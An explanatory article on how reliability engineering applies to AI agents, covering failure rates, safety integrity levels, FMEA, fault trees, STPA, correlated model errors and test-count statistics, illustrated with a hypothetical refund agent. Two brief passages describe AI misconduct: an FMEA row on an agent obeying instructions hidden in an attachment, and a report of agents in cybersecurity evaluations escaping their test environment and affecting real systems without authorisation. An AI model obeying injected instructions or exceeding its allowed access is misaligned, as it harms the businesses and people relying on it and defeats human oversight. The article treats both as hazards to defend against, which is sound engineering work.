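# How engineers assess the reliability of AI systems, and whether the discipline is still immature

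## What does it mean to state how reliable an AI system is?

Reliability engineering estimates how often systems fail and under which conditions, and looks for ways to make them fail less. It grew out of military electronics after the Second World War (Leveson, 2003, *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*), and engineers now apply it to aircraft, power stations, chemical plants and medical devices. In this field, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions.

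Companies have since put machine learning systems into cars, hospitals and customer service. Some are image classifiers, which label pictures. Others are AI agents, models that work through many steps and act through software tools. Engineers have begun to ask how reliable these systems are, as they would for a brake or a pump, but they disagree about how much of the older practice applies.

A hypothetical online shop runs a customer-service agent that reads refund requests, looks up the orders and issues payments itself. The agent handles 10,000 requests a day, and the shop wants it to take a harmful action on fewer than 1 in 100,000. At exactly that limit, the agent would take one harmful action every ten days on average, or 36 or 37 a year. If every request carries the same small chance of harm, independently of the others, about 37% of ten-day periods will pass with no harmful action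 and about 26% will contain two or more, so even two weeks without one would be very weak evidence that the agent meets the limit.

### The parts of a reliability claim

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, an operational envelope and documented evidence. If any of the three is missing, the refund agent's figure of 1 in 100,000 has no definite meaning.

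A failure is an event, defined in advance, in which the system does not do what it should or does what it must not. The definition has to be narrow enough that engineers can count failures. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that any underperformance against the intended function can count as a failure. For the shop, that would put a clumsy sentence in the same category as a payment to a thief. A usable list of harmful actions might include a payment to someone with no right to it, a payment larger than the price of the order, the disclosure of another customer's details, and a promise that the shop's policy does not allow. As a precedent for the last item, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and the dispute ended before a tribunal in British Columbia in 2024.

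Pan and colleagues would also count unacceptable processes as failures, not just wrong outcomes. By their definition, an agent fails if it pays the right amount after opening a file it had no permission to read. It succeeds if it notices that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person. That seems right for harm, but an agent could avoid all harm by passing every request to the staff, without helping anyone. The shop therefore needs a second rate, for requests left unresolved.

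A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, under stated conditions of use. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, and engineers count it in demands, hours, miles or tool calls. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to perform its function, here one refund request. A tool call is an individual operation, such as a database lookup, that an agent carries out through software. Three harmful actions in a month amount to 1 in 100,000 if the agent handled 300,000 requests, and to 1 in 1,000 if it handled 3,000. The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If the agent makes five tool calls per request, 1 harmful action in 100,000 requests is also 1 in 500,000 tool calls, so a vendor can quote a lower rate for the same agent by counting tool calls instead of requests.

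The operational envelope, called the operational design domain for vehicles, is the set of conditions under which the claim is meant to hold. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) illustrates why engineers insist on one. When a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody concludes that the brakes failed, because no brake could have stopped the car in that distance. For an AI system, Pan and colleagues include in the envelope the intended users, the kinds of input, the assumptions about connected tools, the expected changes in context, and the adversarial conditions. The shop might restrict its claim to requests in English, for orders under 500 dollars, under the current refund policy. It must also decide whether to include customers who are trying to cheat the agent. Leaving them out makes the claim easier to support but less useful, since fraudsters will write to the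 agent anyway. Even inside a fixed envelope, the rate depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs the system receives in real use.

Finally, evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it applies to only one configuration. When someone changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow, the old results may no longer apply, so Pan and colleagues want the change documented and the affected parts tested again. Calling the refund agent "99.9% reliable" omits the period, the configuration, the types of request and the definition of harm. A complete statement might read: "From March to May, with the model version and policy text unchanged, the agent took four harmful actions, as defined in the attached list, in 920,000 English-language requests for orders under 500 dollars."

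### Accuracy, capability and safety

Developers usually report a model's average accuracy instead, meaning the share of tasks it gets right on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. An agent with 99.9% accuracy on realistic refund requests would still make about ten mistakes a day at the shop's volume, and the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. One such agent might err only by asking for receipts it did not need, and another only by paying people who returned nothing. Their accuracy is identical, but the second takes harmful actions a hundred times as often as the shop's target permits, while the first comfortably meets the target.

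Pan and colleagues treat average accuracy as a measure of capability, or what a system can do. Reliability is how regularly the system does it in its actual surroundings, without unacceptable side effects. The two differ more when a model is one part of a larger system. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves a procedure that has been replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong although no single component appears to have failed, and testing the language model alone would not have revealed the problem.

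Safety is also distinct from reliability. Leveson defines it as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it makes its product consistently while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. A system that fails often can still be safe if it always fails into a harmless state.

Leveson's best-known example, a pressure tank, shows that making a system more reliable can make it less safe. If engineers strengthen the tank relative to its working pressure, for instance with thicker walls, it will burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure inside will be higher and the damage worse. The textbook chapter *Safety*, which applies the example to machine learning, adds a valve that lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous. With the valve, even a tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safe. The chapter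 compares most work on a model's accuracy and robustness (its steadiness under small changes of input) to thickening the walls, because such work makes mistakes rarer but does nothing to limit the harm from those that still occur.

The same trade-off appears in the refund agent as soon as severity, the amount of harm a failure does, enters the sum. Pan and colleagues offer a simple formula:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

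Suppose one version of the agent makes a wrongful payment on 1 request in 100,000 and loses 50 dollars each time. A newer version makes one on 1 request in 1,000,000, but its payments have no limit and the average loss is 5,000 dollars. The expected loss per request rises from 0.05 cents to 0.5 cents, even though the new version fails a tenth as often. A rule outside the model that sends every payment above 100 dollars to a member of staff would work like the relief valve. The average loss can also mislead, since Pan and colleagues describe the severity of agent failures as commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

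Leveson concludes from cases like the tank that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". This is only a partial objection to measuring failure rates. Much of the conflict between reliability and safety goes away if the shop defines failure at the level of the whole system and counts the harms themselves as failures, as the refund target does. But that doesn't cover harms nobody thought to list. When the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its landing legs unfolded and produced a brief, expected signal. As instructed, the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and software both met their requirements. A failure rate measured against those requirements would have been zero until impact, and more testing against them would not have changed it.

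### What a learned component is

In a conventional program, an engineer writes the rule, for example that the customer gets a refund if they returned the goods within thirty days. A learned component is instead a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a training procedure changes until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as pictures with their labels or texts with their continuations. The examples therefore serve as the specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that the function behaves smoothly between the examples, so that an input lying between two known cases gets a response lying between the two known answers. Sometimes training picks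 up a pattern the engineers did not intend. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. The refund agent does have written instructions in ordinary language, but how it applies them to an unusual request depends on what it learned in training, and no document sets that out.

### How established industries work

Safety-critical industries had a working procedure long before machine learning, which the National Academies describe in eight steps. Engineers search for hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and devise a safeguard against it. They write the safeguards into safety requirements, along with the performance and reliability the system must reach, and then design and build to those requirements. Next, they verify and validate the system. Once it is in service, its operators maintain it and watch for anomalies and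 degradation. Throughout, engineers keep the records that a certifying body may demand. Many industries gather the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specified system is right for its purpose. Suppose the shop requires that the agent pay out no more than 100 dollars without approval. A tester can verify this by attempting an unapproved refund of 101 dollars and confirming that the software blocks it. Validation would also consider a thief who files fifty claims of 99 dollars each, since the agent could pay them all without violating the requirement.

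A learned component disrupts this sequence when engineers compare the product with its specification. The National Academies note that it is unclear even how to specify formally that an image contains a car, and that mathematical proof methods do not scale to large neural networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing to verify these networks.

The industries also differ in how they reach their results. In civil aviation, according to Leveson's white paper, engineers trace each hazard to components and give every component a reliability target, so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's figure. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022, which means that a person who took one flight every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Nuclear engineers rely on several independent barriers, all of which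 must fail before an accident can happen. Leveson attributes part of both industries' success to how slowly their basic designs change, because lessons from past accidents still apply to the next model. AI developers replace their models far more often than aircraft makers replace their designs, so they can rely much less on such lessons.

### How rare is rare enough?

According to the National Academies, engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to agree on what level of risk is tolerable. Calculation alone can't determine that level, and it differs between a passenger aircraft and a military one of the same type. Several industries have nevertheless specified tolerable levels numerically.

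The most famous reliability targets come from aviation. *AC 25.1309-1B*, an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, ties the permitted probability of a failure condition to its severity. A major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may occur at most on the order of once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous condition and once in a billion for a catastrophic one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The last limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, although people often quote it as a limit for the whole aircraft. An aircraft with a hundred such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a combined rate of one in 10 million hours.

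A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long to test an aircraft, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. If two independent channels each have a 3 in 100,000 probability of failing during a flight hour, and only the loss of both is catastrophic, the probability of catastrophe in that hour is 0.9 in a billion. This calculation is invalid if one cause can disable both channels, so the FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. It treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The FAA regards the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, and meeting them is evidence for approval but may not be enough.

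Outside aviation, the common reference is IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe rises too far. It defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and sets a target for each. Engineers state the target as the probability of a dangerous failure per demand if the function has to act no more than once a year, and as dangerous failures per hour if it acts more often or continuously. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs reprints the per-demand targets.

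| Level | Per demand (at most one demand a year) | Per hour (more frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand unit suits a valve that sits idle until it is needed. If the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years and the valve fails to close on 1 demand in 100, an unprotected surge will occur about once in 1,000 years. To earn a level, a system must meet the numerical target, but the standard also requires suitable development processes and, for the hardware, a minimum of redundancy. The edition in force dates from 2010. A draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds a clarification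 about artificial intelligence to the scope, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives an expected publication date of early 2027.

The refund agent's rating in this table depends on the unit. The agent receives about 417 requests an hour, so the per-hour column applies. Its target of one harmful action in 100,000 requests permits roughly 0.004 harmful actions an hour, over 400 times the ceiling for SIL 1. In the per-demand column, which does not apply to such a system, the same target would look like SIL 4, the level that the National Academies associate with the flight controls of an airliner. To get under the SIL 1 ceiling, the agent would have to keep harmful actions below about 1 in 42 million requests. A shop has no reason to require this where the harm is a misdirected payment that it can recover or write off. If the same agent approved doses of medicine at the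 same pace, 1 in 100,000 would be a poor target.

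## How can the failures of a learned system be found in advance?

The Mars Polar Lander crashed because of a failure that nobody had listed. To avoid such failures, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, before they start counting failures. Researchers have tried three of the older hazard analysis methods on AI.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

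Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in six steps. Analysts list the functions of each part, or the steps of a process. They then identify the ways each item could go wrong, which are called failure modes. For each mode, they describe the effect and score its severity from 1 to 10. They look for the cause and score how likely it is. They also record how anyone would notice the failure, and give a high score if nobody is likely to. Finally, they multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number, which the team uses to decide what to work on first.

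Suppose the shop scores "the agent pays a thief" at 7 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 8 for detection, which multiply to 224. "The agent asks for a receipt it does not need" might get 2, 8 and 3, which multiply to 48. The scores are only ranks, so their product is not a probability or an expected loss. If a leak of the whole customer database scores 10, 1 and 4, its product is 40, which ranks it below the unnecessary receipt. The shop should therefore review its most severe failures whatever their product.

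An analyst also has to know where in an AI system to look. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels:

- Technical component: the model, its data or the supporting software produces something wrong, such as a misread date.
- Operational loop: each output looks plausible, but the cycle of gathering information, deciding and acting goes wrong. The agent picks the wrong tool, trusts an old note or retries without limit.
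- Agent conduct: the agent does something outside its authority, or breaches privacy or honesty.
- Network and governance: the fault lies in how several agents pass work to each other, or in how people oversee them.

The middle two levels are easy to confuse. An agent can carry out every check in its loop and still open a file it had no right to open, because no check covered that file. One incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe some recent cybersecurity evaluations in which an agent found a network route out of its test environment, continued past the intended boundary and affected real systems without authorisation, while the people running the test oversaw it only weakly. The scheme is a diagnostic aid, and their case studies do not test whether analysts find more failures with it than without it.

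Pan and colleagues also give a general FMEA table for AI systems. A version for the refund agent might begin like this:

| Failure | Level | Cause | Sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies last month's refund policy | Component | The document store still holds the old text | Errors on a fixed set of known cases | Version check; new tests after each policy change |
| Pays the same request twice | Operational loop | The payment tool times out and the agent retries | Repeated calls for one order | Payment software rejects a second refund on an order |
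| Treats a customer as exempt from returning goods | Operational loop | The customer made the claim in an earlier message and the agent stored it | The same unsupported statement recurs | Only the order database can supply such facts |
| Obeys an instruction hidden in an attachment | Agent conduct | The model reads the attachment alongside the shop's own instructions | A tool call unrelated to the request | Separate software compares each payment with the order |
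| A checking agent approves a wrongful payment | Network and governance | It sees only the first agent's summary | The checker almost never disagrees | The checker reads the original documents |

Most of these safeguards are outside the model. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like that of an untrusted service account. Written instructions can guide the agent, but a separate mechanism that the agent cannot switch off has to enforce the limits.

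### Fault trees

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. *JFTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models use such trees, describes the method as top-down and deductive. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause. Logic gates join the causes, with an OR gate where any one is enough and an AND gate where all must occur.

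For the shop, the top event could be a payment to someone with no right to it. Beneath it is an AND gate, because the agent must propose the payment and a checker must let it through. The agent's proposal might have three causes, joined by an OR gate: the agent misidentifies the customer (0.5% of requests), misreads the policy (0.3%) or obeys a hidden instruction (0.2%). For rare events, the analyst can add the probabilities under an OR gate, which gives about 1% here. Under an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities if the events are independent. If the checker misses 1% of wrongful payments, the result is about 1 in 10,000 requests, ten times the shop's limit.

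In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose building such a fault tree from an FMEA. Their sample list of failure modes covers data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people, from labelling errors to users who trust the system too much. The probabilities of these failures are harder to obtain than the list. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that the tools that assemble fault trees automatically rely on failure probabilities from data sheets, and no such data sheet exists for an agent built on a language model.

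### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Engineers use FMEA and fault trees to look for things that could break. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which nothing breaks. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, where a controller can be a program, a person or a department.

The analysis usually has four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and then, in the words of *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), invert each hazard into a constraint. The shop's hazard might be paying an unverified claim, and the constraint that no payment goes out until someone has confirmed the return. Next, they draw the control structure, in which managers set the policy, the agent applies it, the payment software carries out the agent's orders, and bank records and complaints provide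 feedback. They then go through every control action and ask when taking, omitting or mistiming it would be unsafe. The agent could pay when nothing is owed, refuse when something is, or pay before the warehouse has opened the parcel. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could happen. For example, a courier's scan might register an empty box as a returned parcel. The scanner, the database and the agent would all have worked as specified, and an FMEA of any one of them might reveal no fault.

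STPA produces a set of safety requirements. It does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so it cannot show that the agent stays under 1 in 100,000. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and reward, notes that the steps map clearly onto engineered components but need a new interpretation for a trained neural network. A network has no written rules in which analysts could trace an unsafe action. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) extends the method with guidelines for machine learning systems whose harms go beyond death, damaged property and pollution.

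### What trials on machine learning systems found

In the most detailed trial, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system. They held workshops with 15 artists who used such systems, interviewed 8 people who built or evaluated them, and analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and use by artists. Each analysis of one stage took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

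For the training data, FMEA identified 22 failure modes and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both revealed a problem that the analysts had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove new English words, including those used by particular social groups, and the finished model would serve those groups badly. Only STPA revealed a failure between people, in which the team responsible for ethical requirements sends them to the product team too late. This is partly because the analysts chose to include the teams as controllers in their STPA diagram, while their FMEA covered only the filtering steps.

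It is harder to tell what the two methods missed. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, and none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They compared their lists with failures already reported in research and the media, which can show that a finding is new but not how many failures both methods missed. To find that out, someone would have to write the list before release and compare it with what later went wrong.

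Another obstacle is that STPA takes a lot of expert labour, and some developers now have language models do part of it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA of such a tool. The hazards included an unlogged model call, two documents that came from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a tampered system description that steered the whole analysis. If the shop had a language model draft the table above, the shop would have to consider these hazards and the chance that the drafting model overlooks the same things as the agent.

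### Why the list stays incomplete

The National Academies give reasons why no list of a learned component's failures can be complete, although better analysts would find more of them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) looks for departures from what a part is supposed to do, but training examples only partly define what a learned component is supposed to do. The National Academies want engineers to specify how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary, for example in the lighting of a picture. Analysts can then at least look for gaps along those dimensions.

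Accidental correlations, like the snow behind the bears, are hard to spot because the test pictures often contain them too. One way to find them is to alter details that should not matter, such as the background, and see if the answer changes. The shop could resubmit a request under a different name or with worse spelling. This works only for details that somebody thinks to alter.

Many systems also operate in what the National Academies call open worlds, where new things appear even inside the operational envelope. A self-driving car will meet a kind of vehicle that did not exist when its developers trained it. A thief might start sending the refund agent AI-generated photographs of broken goods. Developers must notice what is new, collect examples and retrain the system, which then needs a new analysis.

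Engineers add a detector that raises an alarm at unfamiliar inputs, but the detector is itself a learned component. Neural networks tend to learn only the features that their training task requires, so the detector may miss a new kind of input if it differs in a feature that never varied in the training data. A detector trained on real photographs of broken cups, for example, might respond to the shape of the crack and ignore the traces of an image generator. Engineers cannot simply train the detector on novelties, because once they have collected an example they will usually want to train the system to handle it. They can hold back some known novelties and measure how many the detector catches, but the result applies to future novelties only if they resemble the ones held back. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check this assumption before deployment. The detector that decides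 whether a system is still inside its envelope has a similar problem. A car restricted to clear weather has to recognise fog, and the vision system that looks for fog also makes errors.

Standard training adds to the problem because it minimises the average error, so a model may improve on common cases while getting worse on rare ones. The National Academies would set a separate accuracy target for each scenario, and they also want systems to hedge by acting cautiously when unsure. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down until it can, and the refund agent could likewise pass doubtful cases to the staff. Hedging offers some protection against unlisted failures, since a system can respond cautiously even if nobody has named the cause. This requires the component's stated confidence to be accurate, so that it is right 99 times in 100 when it reports 99%, and engineers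 have to calibrate that confidence on data that resemble real use.

The National Academies also suggest having several teams write the requirements separately, and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. However, the teams might have overlooked the same things. Fault trees have the same problem when an analyst multiplies the probabilities of several failures, because this assumes that the failures are independent.

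### When two checks fail together

Suppose the refund agent still proposes a wrongful payment on 1% of requests, or 100 a day, and the shop adds a second checker. The shop's limit is one wrongful payment in ten days, and each checker misses 1% of wrongful payments. If their misses are independent, both miss the same payment 1 time in 10,000, and a wrongful payment gets through about once in 100 days, a tenth of the limit. If the second checker misses 30% of what the first one missed, both miss 3 in 1,000, and a wrongful payment gets through about every three days, roughly three times the limit. Testing each checker separately would give the same results in both cases.

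A common-cause failure is one in which several components fail for the same reason. Here, both checkers might accept the same forged letter. Tunctürk and colleagues allow for this with a standard method, the beta factor, which assigns a fraction of the best component's failures to a cause that makes every component fail at once. If such a cause accounts for 30% of a checker's 1% miss rate, the joint miss rate cannot fall below 0.3%, however many similar checkers the shop adds.

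It is often reasonable to assume that hardware parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that engineers can put redundant parts in separate housings, with separate power supplies and no electrical connection. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. Engineers therefore tried having separate teams write different programs from one specification and letting the programs vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 versions of a missile-defence program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

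Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting configurations produced a program that passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Programs written by different agents, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

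Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote across all possible groups of three. Much of that gain comes from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures. Voting protects well against an unusually weak program but much less against a mistake that most of the group shares.

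### Do language models make the same mistakes?

The shop's checkers would probably be language models, and the evidence suggests that these also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Even models with unrelated errors would agree somewhat more often than 33%, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But the more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make them better at catching each other's mistakes.

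*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports experiments closer to the shop's problem. Pairs of agents did retail and financial tasks, including applying a refund policy, and ordinary code scored the results. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another running the same model. The first failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. The second agent therefore failed on 92% of the tasks that the first had failed, compared with 30% in the example. A bad handover could explain some of this, but agents that worked in parallel without seeing each other's output showed the same pattern. However, the tasks were hard for these models, and the overlap could be different for checkers that fail only 1% of the time.

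Several studies express the overlap as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation *ρ*, a common formula gives

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that graded text, which makes the panel worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, that would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 votes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models made rough numerical estimates, thirty estimates from different models would be worth only 1.65 independent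 ones.

Using a different model as the second checker weakened the association between the two agents' failures in the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, but not by much in practical terms. With a model from another company, the second agent still failed on 87% of the cases that the first had failed. Once the models differed, whether they came from the same company made no consistent difference. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, while the study of numerical estimates found no detectable difference between models of the same family and the rest. One possible reason is that some inputs are hard for every model. If so, another vendor's model will not help much, and the shop needs a different kind of check. A forged letter cannot deceive a payment cap in ordinary software, although a wrong price in the order database could still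 affect both the cap and the agent.

Different models' failures need not be correlated. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official web pages on nine chemicals and vote on which hazard warnings applied. On the seven chemicals with several warnings, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69 and the weakest made 30 in 70. If the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have been wrong together about three times, but the vote was wrong only once. This is weak evidence, because there were so few chemicals and all seven of the middle model's errors concerned the same one. The vote also did not clearly beat the best model alone.

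The same study draws attention to the part that combines the answers. If this voter fails with probability *v*, then

P(system fails) = *v* + (1 − *v*) × P(at least two of the three models fail)

Adding models can shrink the last term but not *v*. In the chemical example, a voter that failed on 5% of demands would largely cancel the advantage of voting over using the middle model alone.

An analyst who cannot justify assuming that components fail independently can still set limits on how often they fail together. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors, both will miss the same error between 0 and 1% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by measuring how often components succeed together. In a test with four agents, all four succeeded on 53% of tasks. Using data on single agents and pairs, the method could guarantee a rate of only 25%, and adding data on groups of three raised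 this to 41%. The guarantee is still well below the observed rate, but it does not assume independence, which the experiments contradict.

For very rare failures, even this becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely still show no joint failures, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. The shop's case is more manageable. If its staff ran 10,000 staged wrongful payments past both checkers, they should see about 1 joint miss if the checkers were independent and about 30 with the overlap in the example.

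## How many tests does a claimed failure rate need?

Because the failure rates of an AI system's parts are hard to combine, the shop might prefer to test the refund agent as a whole. It would draw realistic requests at random, run them through the system and count the harmful actions. A month's worth of requests with no harmful action would be just enough to support the claim of fewer than 1 harmful action per 100,000 requests.

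### The bound after a clean test

Suppose that each request has the same probability *p* of ending in a harmful action, independently of the others. A single request then passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* requests in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Engineers usually look for the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

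(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

This value is the upper confidence bound at 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results. To find the number of tests for the shop's limit, set *p* to 1 in 100,000 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,600

After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is approximately −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p* when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both versions for engineers who work with IEC 61508.

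A perfect score on a benchmark of 500 tasks would only support a failure rate below 0.6%, which is 600 times the shop's limit. Agents rarely get near a perfect score. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) collected published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark, and the median agent failed 27.2% of the tasks on the easiest benchmark and 76.7% on the hardest. These failures are mostly unsolved tasks rather than harmful actions, so they are weak evidence of how often the refund agent would cause harm. But test sets of this size and difficulty cannot measure a rate as low as 1 in 100,000.

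It is easy to misread "95% confidence" as a 95% probability that the agent meets its limit. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, it means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The test can also turn away good agents. An agent that takes a harmful action on 1 request in 200,000 is twice as good as it has to be, and it would still get through 299,600 requests without one only 22% of the time. The shop can make the test fairer by allowing a few failures and running more requests:

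| Harmful actions allowed | Requests needed | Days of normal traffic | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in a million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299,600 | 30 | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 47 | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 63 | 97% |
| 3 | 775,000 | 78 | 99% |

The shop has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans for no failures, sees one, and only then extends the run to 474,000, an agent exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Each failure also raises the number of tests needed when the limit is much looser. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies learned by trial and reward, requires 45 episodes without a failure to support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence, and 77, 105 or 132 episodes after one, two or three failures.

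Test results are often inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore gives three verdicts on an agent: pass, fail and inconclusive. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, and after 50 trials the lower end of the confidence interval is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. Comparing two options is even harder when their rates are close. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tried to certify which of several next actions was best for an agent after something had gone wrong. It found that 128 runs per action were nearly always enough when the gap was 40 percentage points, but 512 were almost never enough when the gap was 6 points. If the shop wants to know whether a new prompt has reduced harmful actions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 120,000, it will need far more requests than it needed for the original claim.

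### Targets that no test can reach

The same arithmetic gives impractically long test times for the targets used in aviation. Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a single unit on a test bench would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand units running side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is a poor basis for an estimate.

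Repairing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractical amount of testing. Engineers make this extrapolation with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The flight target, for a system that handles ten inputs a second, is fewer than 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the trend continued, the program would reach that target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd fault. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

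The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report on tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times, so each further gain in reliability took proportionally longer. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Reliability growth models usually assume that a repair does no damage. This is a serious omission for a safety-critical system, because a bad repair can make the failure rate much worse, and engineers can only rule this out by running the repaired program for a long time.

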